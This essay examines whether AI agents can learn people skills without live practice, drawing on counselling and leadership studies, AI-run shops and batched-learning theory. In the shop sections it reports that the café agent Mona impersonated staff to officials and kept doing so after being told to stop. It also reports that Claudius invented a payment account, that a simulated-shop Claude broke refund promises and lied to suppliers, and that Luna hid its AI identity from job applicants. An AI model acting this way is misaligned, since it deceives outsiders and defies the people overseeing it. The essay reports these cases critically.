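Negotiators can learn a lot without negotiating. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999), in *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, gave students two written cases that used the same strategy, which was to make the terms of a deal depend on a future event. For example, a theatre that expects poor ticket sales and a producer who expects good ones can agree on a fee that rises with sales. Students who had to compare the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later face-to-face negotiation as those who read them separately. The comparison probably helped them notice what the cases had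 in common despite their different details.

*Learning Negotiation Skills* (Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven, 2003) compared four kinds of training. People who had watched skilled negotiators improved the most but were the least able to explain what they had learned. They seem to have picked up tacit knowledge just by watching. So text and demonstrations taught people one strategy that they could use with a live opponent in a classroom exercise. Neither experiment tested whether they would still use it a year later.

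### Practising on actors and language models

Trainers have long used simulated people. Salespeople rehearse with colleagues, and medical students interview standardised patients, who are actors trained to present the same case to every student. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites meta-analyses in which this kind of practice improved communication skills and confidence. But the practice is expensive because every conversation takes an actor's time and often a supervisor's.

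Louie and colleagues replaced both the practice patient and the person giving feedback with language models. Experienced counsellors helped to design simulated patients who were vague, ambivalent or resistant to advice. A second model, trained on experts' comments, gave feedback on each message the novice counsellor sent. It pointed out strengths, explained what the novice should have been aiming for and suggested a different reply. The researchers randomly assigned 94 novices to practise with the patients alone or with feedback too, in a 75-minute session.

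| Skill | Change with practice alone (d) | Change with practice and feedback (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | −0.52 | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Suggestions (a fall is an improvement) | −0.39 | −0.28 (not significant) |

The group with feedback also got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what a patient had said (d = 0.32 to 0.39), while the other group did not. The feedback group also did better on empathy, by 0.72 standard deviations.

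Both groups learned to give less premature advice, probably because the simulated patients responded sceptically to it. But the patients reacted much the same whether or not a counsellor was empathetic. Counsellors without feedback had no sign that empathy helped, so they gradually dropped it. A language model trained against the same patients would have had a similar incentive to drop empathy, unless its reward included it.

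Counsellors learned something from the feedback that they did not learn from practice, but the study was short and doesn't show whether clients would benefit. Software scored the counsellors' skills by analysing the transcripts. Louie and colleagues cite other studies which found that suggestions given during a conversation can distract learners and leave them worse off when the help stops. However, the customer support agents who had followed their software's advice closely kept some of their improvement when the software failed.

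Researchers can also use simulated people to measure skill. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) asked 249 people to lead teams in puzzles such as finding out why a machine had broken down. Each leader had three followers, and everyone had clues the others lacked. The leader had to draw out the clues in conversation and then estimate the probability of each of five answers. Every leader worked with six randomly assigned human teams and six teams of language models.

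Leaders who did well with one kind of team tended to do well with the other. The correlation between their scores was 0.67, but six puzzles measure a person's skill imperfectly, and this makes the correlation look weaker than it is. The standard correction is

ρ = r / √(R₁R₂)

where r is the observed correlation and R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests. The corrected figure was 0.81. It was still 0.69 after the researchers allowed for each leader's intelligence, typing speed and ability to solve such puzzles alone. With both kinds of team, good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth in their conversations, but didn't use more words.

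This doesn't show that people become better leaders by leading language models, since a test can identify skilled people without teaching them anything. Weidmann and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the scores predict success in a real job, and their followers were all trying to solve the puzzle, whereas some employees don't try to do the task they're given. The researchers found that leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with people but not with language models. Louie's simulated patients also responded to emotion unrealistically. Someone who practised only on such partners might become good at collecting information but neglect the people giving it.

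### Is there too little feedback or too little to learn?

Therapists' lack of improvement has two plausible explanations. One is that professionals learn little from live contact alone, because they rarely find out what worked. The other is that people may be so hard to predict that a competent beginner is already close to the best anyone can do at these skills.

If some people are reliably much better at a skill than others, the skill can't have a low ceiling. In the American counselling centre, only about 1% of the variation in clients' improvement depended on which therapist they had. From the study's estimates, a therapist better than five in six colleagues would achieve an average improvement of about 1.05, compared with 0.94 for an average therapist. *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression* (2026) also reports that differences between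 therapists explained only a modest share of clients' outcomes. We would expect such small differences if the skill had a low ceiling, but also if all therapists had equally poor feedback and so none had found a much better method.

Leaders differed far more. In the puzzles, those one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those one standard deviation below solved 10%. There was clearly room to do better at getting information out of other people. But a puzzle with a correct answer is more predictable than a client's life, and nobody has shown that the weaker leaders could have learned to do what the stronger ones did.

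Another test is whether an outsider can beat experienced professionals. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with simple statistical formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas were better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and worse in only 8. In a 1970 experiment, a formula fitted to each clinician's own diagnoses was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it applied the same rule every time. So the experts could have judged more accurately from the same evidence, though the formulas were often wrong too. The AI that outdid professional canvassers shows that they were also well short of what was possible, though no amount of practice would have let them supply facts as quickly as it did.

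The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change the feedback people get but not how much they practise. The results for novice counsellors and weaker teachers favour the feedback explanation. The debaters who received coaching and data on their past conversations gained only a point, which fits better with a low ceiling on skill, at least for people typing at human speed. Perhaps feedback can do a lot for beginners and struggling professionals but less for people who are already good.

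The best test for therapy would be to randomly assign some established therapists to regular coaching on recordings of their sessions, keep all the therapists' caseloads the same, and compare outcomes for clients they met later. If the coached therapists did better with new clients, poor feedback had been holding them back. If they didn't, it would seem more likely that they had already reached their ceiling, though the coaching might have been bad. The trial would have to be large because the differences between therapists are so small.

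Under either explanation, more conversations with people would not, alone, improve an AI system much. If feedback is the problem, the developer also needs to know how the conversations turned out, and that information has to come from real people, even if only through recordings. If the ceiling is low, a system trained on text might match experienced professionals fairly easily, and live practice would not improve it much more.

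These studies can't show that people could learn such skills without any live contact. Even a novice counsellor has been talking to people since early childhood, and has learned from them how to take turns, notice boredom and apologise. The research measures what years of professional practice add to that. It can't show whether text could also replace the earlier learning, because every human professional already had it before training.

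## How do AI agents fare at running shops, selling and managing staff?

Most people who run a shop have already dealt with customers and colleagues for years. Since 2025, the San Francisco startup Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of real shops without training them for the job. The agents had to sell, buy stock and, in the later shops, hire and manage staff.

### A refrigerator in Anthropic's office

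The first shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month in early 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff filled the refrigerator and posed as the wholesaler. Claudius also kept notes, because the business's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

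The shop lost money. Its customers, nearly all Anthropic employees, talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it let many others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount if 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

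Claudius also lost money without any pressure from customers. It quoted prices for metal cubes before finding out what they cost, and the shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought cubes that it then sold at a loss. It did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that a second attempt went much better. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business added refrigerators in New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer versions of Claude and given Claudius a customer database, a proper web browser, a record of what it had paid for each item, and a way to collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before answering a request.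 This raised its prices and lengthened its delivery estimates, but made both more realistic.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and the number of refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

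Some of the improvement may also have come from easier customers, because Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Wall Street Journal reporters, who were new to this, got a vending agent in their newsroom to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Claudius improved because people watched it deal with real customers, then wrote better instructions and built better tools. Anthropic didn't train a model to run a shop in either phase. In the persuasion experiments, too, the developers learned what had worked on earlier participants and used it in the instructions. This supports the claim that developers need live people to find a system's faults, but not that the system itself must practise on them.

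### Andon Market

On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, also built on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna had to open a shop and make a profit. It chose the books, candles and prints on sale, set the prices and opening hours, and hired painters and shop assistants. Andon Labs legally employs the assistants and guarantees their pay.

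Luna held about 20 job interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It offered some applicants a job after a single call. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna didn't always tell applicants it was an AI, and that it said mentioning this in an advertisement would "confuse candidates". The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. The shop closed for three days because Luna had scheduled nobody, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*.

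One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), which draws on a report in TIME, says Luna replied "no worries" to all 27 late arrivals among the staff. The Next Web says Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training. Both accounts could be true if Luna excused each late arrival on the day and raised the pattern later. The lateness continued for months.

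Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that Luna first proposed a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only when the company asked it to think harder about whether the worker suited the job. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, admitted that this question was leading, according to Nasha Niva, another outlet relaying TIME's reporting. Humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

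The company announced the dismissal on 14 August and said it was the first by an AI boss that it knew of. Luna acted only after heavy prompting, so we can learn little from the case about whether an AI would choose to dismiss someone. Luna's months of inaction are better evidence of how it manages people, and Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

Luna made the same kind of mistake in July, when it was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. An employee warned it that they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. News Anyway reports that Luna recorded this as "no issue". Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal on seven leading models and says most would have made the same decision as Luna. But replaying the final decision can't show whether another model would have noticed the problem months earlier without help.

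The shop could also be frustrating for customers. They order by talking to Luna on a telephone, but when two doctors tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the assistant to take payment. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, though it didn't answer some of theirs. The Next Web reports that the mugs arrived broken.

The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Five months' rent, $37,500, would explain nearly all of the fall if it came out of that account. Sales would then have roughly covered the stock, wages and other costs. That would be better than the headlines suggest, but in September Slashdot relayed a report from a journalist who had visited and found no customers.

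### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, run by an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. Mona handled utilities, permits and job advertisements efficiently, but then ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode, according to the company's account quoted in Willison (2026).

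Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. On some days it ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In The Star's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), Petersson blames Mona's context window, because past orders eventually no longer fit in it. By May, the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

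Mona also often messaged baristas outside working hours, PC Gamer reports. It wrote to the city's alcohol licensing officials under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that they would answer a human faster. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the company told Mona to stop, but it then did the same thing under another employee's name.

The officials had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and Willison objects to demonstrations that take up the time of outsiders like them. Agents also don't always try to please the people they deal with. In its emails, Mona was willing to deceive one group of people to get its work done.

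### Rich in simulation

Before Andon Labs ran any real shops, its founders tested language models on a simulated one. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave each model $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The model had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices over many simulated months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods, while a person finished with $844 in a single attempt. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, a slightly newer model, lost money selling from the real refrigerator.

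One likely reason is that the simulated buyers never spoke. A formula calculated each day's sales from the price, season and weather, so nobody could ask for a discount. The simulation tested whether a model could keep a business going for a long time. Even at this, results were uneven, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run ended with less than the $500 it started with.

A later version added dishonest suppliers and customers who demanded refunds. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of about $8,000 in a simulated year. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

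The same family of models cheated simulated customers out of refunds and excused real employees for being late. The instructions were different, and a model may also behave differently if it can tell that nobody real is involved. A high score on Vending-Bench was therefore a poor predictor of how Claude would treat a shop assistant. Similarly, in customer service tests, good results with simulated customers poorly predicted results with people.

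### Were these failures of skill with people?

Many of the mistakes would have happened even if everyone had communicated by form.

| Cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| Giving way to people | Discount codes for almost anyone who asked; lateness excused for months |
| Lost memory | The forgotten attendance policy and staff rota; repeated orders for the café |
| Missing tools or legal standing | No view of what stock had cost; an assistant with no authority to take payment; a lease that only humans could sign |
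| Poor commercial judgement | Metal cubes priced before checking their cost; eggs for a café without a stove |

Some incidents have more than one cause. An engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius to fix a price now for a large amount of onions to be delivered in January. Seymour responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other if the market price turned out differently. Another employee pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans this kind of contract. The agents had been too eager to please and had also failed to check the law.

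Luna's leniency is hard to separate from its poor memory. A good manager might well say "no worries" to someone who is late for the first time. If Luna couldn't recall earlier late arrivals, each one may have looked like the first. Better records might then have made it stricter without any change in its approach to managing people.

Of the agents' failures, giving way to pressure most clearly involves skill in dealing with people. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. That is plausible, because GPT-4o began flattering users after an update that rewarded their approval. An assistant's job is usually to give people what they ask for, but a shopkeeper has to refuse some requests and a manager sometimes has to insist.

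Claude, running the shop as Claudius, seems to have been able to hold a price but not inclined to. Better instructions reduced its unwise discounts, and it is hard to see how a few sentences could have done so if the model had no idea how to refuse. This is evidence against the other explanation, that Claude lacked practice and had perhaps never had to learn, as salespeople do, to recognise a customer who will grumble a little and then pay full price.

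Instructions can make an agent stricter on average, but a manager needs to know when to be strict. A worker who has missed a train once needs a different response from one who is late every week, and a reliable worker who suddenly starts arriving late because a parent is ill might need another. Claude's two extremes, the broken refund promise and the 27 excuses, suggest that it was still poor at telling such cases apart. More practice might help, but the results from the shops don't show whether it would have to be with real people.

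These agents also learned little from their live experience. Andon Labs didn't retrain Luna's model on what happened in the shop, so Luna could learn only by writing things down and finding them again later, which it failed to do with its own attendance policy. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the opening, Luna claimed to be "learning by doing" in a way that a simulation would not allow. But it dealt with real employees for months and got little better at it, like the therapists who saw clients for years without improving.

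### A company that benefits from the story

Most of what is known about these shops comes from the companies that ran them. Anthropic sells Claude, and Andon Labs, in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), presents itself as a firm that finds problems in autonomous AI before they cause harm. A clumsy but likeable agent suits both companies. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except marketing for the startup.

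The reported failures probably happened, because companies seldom invent failures that make their product look bad. Outsiders, including the reporters who emptied the vending machine and the doctors who waited for their mugs, have also confirmed several of them. But the companies could choose which incidents to publish. If an agent makes 50 sensible orders and one absurd one, people will remember the absurd one, so nobody can work out an error rate from the anecdotes.

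Andon Labs described the dismissal as "a single event", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The shop has no control group, and a human manager might have lost just as much money with the same rent and budget. The company also changed the model behind Luna more than once, so it is hard to say which model was responsible for what. The case is good evidence that an AI manager can let a problem continue for months, but weak evidence about how often that would happen or whether people would do better in the same shop.

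### Interviewers, debt collectors and sales assistants

Researchers have made fairer comparisons when the AI does one small part of a job thousands of times. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel studied about 70,000 people who applied for customer service jobs through a recruitment firm. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standard test.

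Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The last two figures are nearly equal, so those who started work after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as those hired after a human one. The AI seems to have found a larger number of suitable people without lowering the standard. Its interviews drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision. Of the applicants offered a choice of interviewer, 78% picked the AI.

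Luna also interviewed job applicants, but one of the workers it hired was late for 17 shifts. Luna decided for itself what to ask and whom to hire, whereas the recruitment firm's agent followed a set plan and left the judgement to people. One bad hire proves little, since human managers also make bad hires.

AI did worse when the other person had a reason to resist. *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers who asked people to repay overdue consumer loans, and found the AI callers substantially less effective. Handing the borrowers over to human callers after six days closed much, but not all, of the gap. A year later, borrowers first called by AI had still repaid 1% less of the original overdue amount than those called only by humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

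Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. If they are right, making the AI more fluent or giving it more practice might not solve the problem, because the problem is how people regard the caller rather than what the caller says. However, the one-year follow-up means that the calls took place by early 2024, and voice systems have improved a great deal since then.

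These results may differ from Claude's success at raising donations because the requests were different. The donors gave away part of a small bonus and could feel good about it afterwards, while the borrowers had to repay a lender with their own money, perhaps when they had little to spare. Facts about what a donation achieves also have no obvious equivalent in a call about a debt.

In sales, AI has so far done best with customers who already want to buy. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, tested seven uses of generative AI in randomised experiments with millions of shoppers on a large online marketplace. The effect on sales ranged from nothing to a 16.3% increase, which came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. Shoppers asked it about products they were already considering, so it had to resolve doubts more often than change minds.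 The gains also depended on what the AI replaced, since a quick answer improves greatly on a slow one.

Selling to someone who hasn't asked is a harder test, and the listener's attitude to machines matters again. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial firm to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. When customers weren't told they were talking to a machine, the chatbot sold as much as experienced staff and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%, and customers judged the same chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

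People are more used to AI now, and not everyone seems to be prejudiced against it, since some job applicants chose an AI interviewer. But if the law requires AI sales agents to disclose that they are AI, they could still lose more sales from that than from any lack of skill.

### One call or five months

Short, repeated calls are easier for an AI. The company knows in advance what each call is for and can supply everything the agent needs to remember. A call usually ends before the context window fills up. If it goes badly, the company loses one sale or one applicant, and the next call starts afresh.

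In a shop, mistakes pile up. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 decision out of 1,000, and a job interview involves 20 decisions. The chance of getting through the interview without a serious mistake is

0.999²⁰ ≈ 98%

Over several months of running a shop, the agent might make 2,000 decisions. The chance of making no serious mistake is then

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

Human managers make mistakes too, so much depends on whether somebody notices and corrects them. Losing an attendance policy does lasting harm because it affects every later shift until someone notices. The sum also treats each decision as separate, but a manager's decisions affect one another. If a manager excuses one late arrival, the whole staff learn what they can get away with, and a manager who becomes strict in the fifth month has to deal with people who have learned to expect leniency.

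Developers also learn faster from repeated calls. After 10,000 interviews, a company can compare two ways of asking the same question and keep the better one, and each applicant has a clear outcome within weeks. After five months, Andon Labs had one shop, a handful of employees and one dismissal, which would have been very little data for training Luna.

Data from more shops would help answer this question. According to Slashdot, Andon Labs announced in September that it was opening its platform to others. If a few hundred small businesses used it, researchers could randomly assign each an AI or human manager with the same budget, and a year later compare profits, staff turnover and how employees felt about their boss.

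## How fast could learning from people go?

Running more shops at once would give AI agents more experience, but the results wouldn't arrive any sooner. If a few hundred agents each ran a shop for a year, they would gain a few hundred years of experience between them, but none of them could learn from its annual accounts until the year was over.

### Counting the rounds

Suppose a skill takes K serial rounds to learn. In each round, the developer releases a policy, waits a time d for the outcomes and spends a time u on the update. The whole course takes about

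time = K × (d + u)

Extra customers add data to each round, but they don't make anyone decide faster, so d stays the same. The examples below assume an update takes five hours, about as long as one cycle of Cursor's coding model. They are only illustrations, because nobody knows how many rounds these skills would need.

| What the developer waits for | Delay | 100 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
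| The end of a chat | 10 minutes | 22 days | 2 days |
| A sale that takes 60 days to close | 60 days | 16 years | Under 2 years |
| The end of a school term | 90 days | 25 years | 2.5 years |

Faster computers would speed up learning from chats a lot, because the updates take up nearly all of the time. But when each sale takes 60 days, even instant updates would save only three weeks in 16 years.

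Updates can also be slow because they involve people. Meta produced a new version of its chat characters about every six weeks, although people reply to them within minutes. At that pace, 100 rounds would take more than 11 years. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a new teaching or treatment policy may have to pass slow safety tests before anyone can use it.

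A firm whose sales take 60 days could start with a new group of customers every day and, from day 61, get new results every day. But those results would always be about the policy it was using 60 days earlier. If each improvement depends on the outcome of the one before, the firm would still have to wait 60 days between them, and a chain of 100 improvements would take about 16 years.

### What more people can do

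More people do help a developer tell a real improvement from luck. Suppose one sales pitch succeeds 50% of the time and another 51%. The number of calls needed for each pitch is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The answer is about 39,200 calls per pitch.

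A salesperson who made 1,000 calls a year would need 78 years to test both pitches, 39 for each. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users had one conversation a week, it would take 40 seconds to have as many conversations. But if success meant a sale 60 days later, the results would still take 60 days.

Larger differences take far fewer calls to detect. Telling a pitch that succeeds 55% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time takes fewer than 1,600 calls per pitch, which one person could make in about three years. A large service could also find many small improvements that would take a salesperson more than a lifetime to detect.

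Recording people at work is another way to collect experience in parallel. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience of that job within four months (1,000 times a third of a year is 333 years). For a job made up of short tasks, such as answering support calls, this might cover nearly every situation that comes up.

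The recordings would cover less of a manager's job. None would follow a decision for more than four months, so they couldn't show whether a new employee worked out after a year. The developer could partly get round this by recording people at different stages, some with new teams and some with old ones, but would have to guess how the stages connect. Forethought accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to shadow the one person in that role.

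Employers may also refuse to share the recordings. Many companies see their data as protection from competitors, and AI firms currently attract business customers by promising not to train on it. Forethought expects AI firms to overcome most of this resistance by paying high prices for the data or by building models that only the company supplying it can use. It concedes that AI would learn more slowly if each company's data stayed separate.

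### How few rounds could be enough?

Mathematicians have studied this question with bandit problems, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses between fixed options and sees a reward only for the one it chose. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. In a batched version, the learner sees the results only at the end of each round of choices.

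Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, analysed a simple method for two options. With two sales pitches, it works like this:

1. Use both pitches equally often in a small first round.
2. If one is clearly better, use only that one from then on. Otherwise, compare them again in a much larger round.
3. In the last round, use whichever pitch has the better average so far.

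A big difference between the pitches shows up in the small first round, before it has cost many sales. A small difference takes longer to find, but each call with the worse pitch costs less. With K rounds and T calls, the worst-case regret grows roughly as

Tᵃ, where a = 1 / (2 − 2¹⁻ᴷ)

For a million calls, this gives the following figures. They leave out constant and slowly growing factors, so they are mainly useful for comparing with each other.

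| Rounds | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| One after every call | 1,000 |

Most of the benefit of continuous learning comes within four or five rounds. The number of rounds needed to match continuous learning grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of calls, so going from a million calls to a billion adds less than one round.

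Perchet and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that checks patients six months after treatment. Their method would finish in a year and a half. A standard method that updates more often could need up to 56 rounds, which would take 28 years.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of options and proved that no method could do as well with substantially fewer rounds. In a simulation with three options and 50,000 trials, learning in four rounds worked almost as well as updating after every trial. Meeting a stricter standard, very low regret whenever one option is clearly better, takes more rounds, but their number still grows only with the logarithm of T.

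These bandit results depend on the options being fixed before the first round. A firm with ten sales pitches could find the best one in a few rounds, but it wouldn't learn how to write a new one. When developers train a language model, each round's version of the model produces replies that earlier versions might never have tried, and the next round builds on them. The bandit results therefore show that choosing between known tactics can be quick, but they don't show how long it takes to discover new ones.

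### Long chains of decisions

In bandit problems, each choice is also separate, whereas in selling, teaching and managing, an early decision affects which situations arise later. Huang and colleagues proved that for some problems with such a sequence of decisions, the number of rounds has to grow with the number of decisions in the sequence, even if the developer collects a lot of data in every round. They give the example of medical treatment in several stages. If the first stage doesn't work, patients may drop out, leaving too few people to learn from in the second.

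For example, suppose a sales call takes 30 remarks, and at each point there are ten possible remarks, all but one of which make the customer hang up. A system that chose at random would get the first six right in one call out of a million. If it made ten million calls in one round, about ten would get that far, which is enough to learn the first six remarks. In the next round it could start with those and learn another six, so it would need five rounds to learn all 30. Making ten times as many calls would add only one remark to each round. Learning all 30 in a single round would take about 10³⁰ calls.

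Five rounds take little time when customers hang up immediately, but a manager's decisions may be months apart. If an employee resigns in February, her manager never gets to conduct her November appraisal, and has to wait for another employee's appraisal to learn how to handle one.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many rounds are enough and how many are unavoidable. Leaving out constant factors, a chain of 30 decisions with ten choices at each needs between 9 and 34 rounds for a million attempts. If each round took 60 days, that would take about one and a half to almost six years. According to *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023), having more than one round doesn't guarantee efficient learning. In the problems it studies, the minimum number of rounds rises with the number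 of features needed to describe a situation, though extremely slowly.

These results are for the hardest problems of a given type and a learner that starts with no knowledge. Real sales calls are easier, since customers will put up with many different remarks. A language model has also read thousands of conversations, so it wouldn't have to learn basics such as how to greet someone.

A developer can also choose a better way to explore. Huang and colleagues found that a system needs fewer rounds if it can try a mixture of policies in the same round instead of giving everybody the same one. They note that fewer rounds might also be enough if the system could start from many different points in the chain. A company could arrange this by putting an AI in charge of some new teams and some that had worked together for years. The AI would then practise the later stages without having to get through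 the early ones first.

### When people adapt to the system

People also learn and change how they respond, which most of these calculations leave out. Quiz takers gave less weight to Claude's advice after it had tried to mislead them, and players in the cooking game found ways to work around awkward partners.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a model changes the behaviour it learns from. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank can retrain its model on the new data, but the new model will change people's behaviour again. The paper proves that repeated retraining quickly settles on a stable model if people react mildly enough and the model's errors have a suitable mathematical form. Without those conditions, it may never settle. According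 to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the usual requirement is that people's reaction to a change in the model is small relative to how sharply the model's errors rise as it moves away from its best setting.

Discounts provide a simple, invented illustration. Suppose customers who hear about a discount start to hold out for one, so that the discount that works best in the next round is

xₜ₊₁ = 10 + s·xₜ

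euros, where xₜ is the present discount and s measures how strongly customers react. If s is 0.5, the discount rises from nothing to 10 euros, then 15, then 17.50, and approaches 20. It covers nine-tenths of the distance within four rounds, or eight months if each round takes 60 days. If s is 0.9, it approaches 100 euros and needs 22 rounds, or more than three and a half years, to get equally close. If s is above 1, the discount keeps rising. More customers per round wouldn't help, because nobody can observe how customers will respond to the next discount until the firm offers it.

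Retraining can also settle on a bad policy. If the firm offered a discount of 20 euros, it would see no reason to change, because customers expect that much and many would leave if they got less. Yet it might earn more by refusing discounts until customers stopped expecting them. Retraining wouldn't lead the firm to do this, because each new policy is the best response to customers as they are now. Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish between a stable model and the best one, though they show that the two are close under certain conditions. A later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), reports that retraining can also settle in reinforcement learning, if people's reactions are limited in a similar way.

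People adapt at different speeds. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, model a population whose response depends on its past behaviour as well as the current system, and in which some groups learn about a new system sooner than others. A 60-day sales trial might therefore end before most customers work out how to get a discount. The developer would have to wait longer, which increases d, or plan for more rounds.

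Some reactions never reach the developer. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) considers systems that get outcome data only for the people they accept. A lender, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Retraining only on the observed outcomes can mislead the system and stop it settling on a stable policy. A sales agent that stopped calling hesitant customers would have this problem, because it would never learn whether any of them later changed their minds.

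If people's responses could change in any way, a few rounds would no longer be enough. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2019), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, show that matching continuous learning would take at least about √(T/A) rounds, where T is the number of interactions and A is the number of options. For a million calls and ten pitches, that is about 316 rounds, or 52 years if each round took 60 days. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, similarly found that delays add to a learner's regret when rewards are stable but multiply it when rewards can change arbitrarily.

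Few customers are trying to defeat the learning algorithm, so they are not that unpredictable. Selling probably lies between the two cases, and negotiating may be closer to the hard one because the other side gains by finding weaknesses. If learning is slow, the world can also change for other reasons before it ends. Gazi and colleagues note that society and health technology can change within a few years, so lessons from 16 years of training might be out of date before the training finished.

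### Shortening the wait

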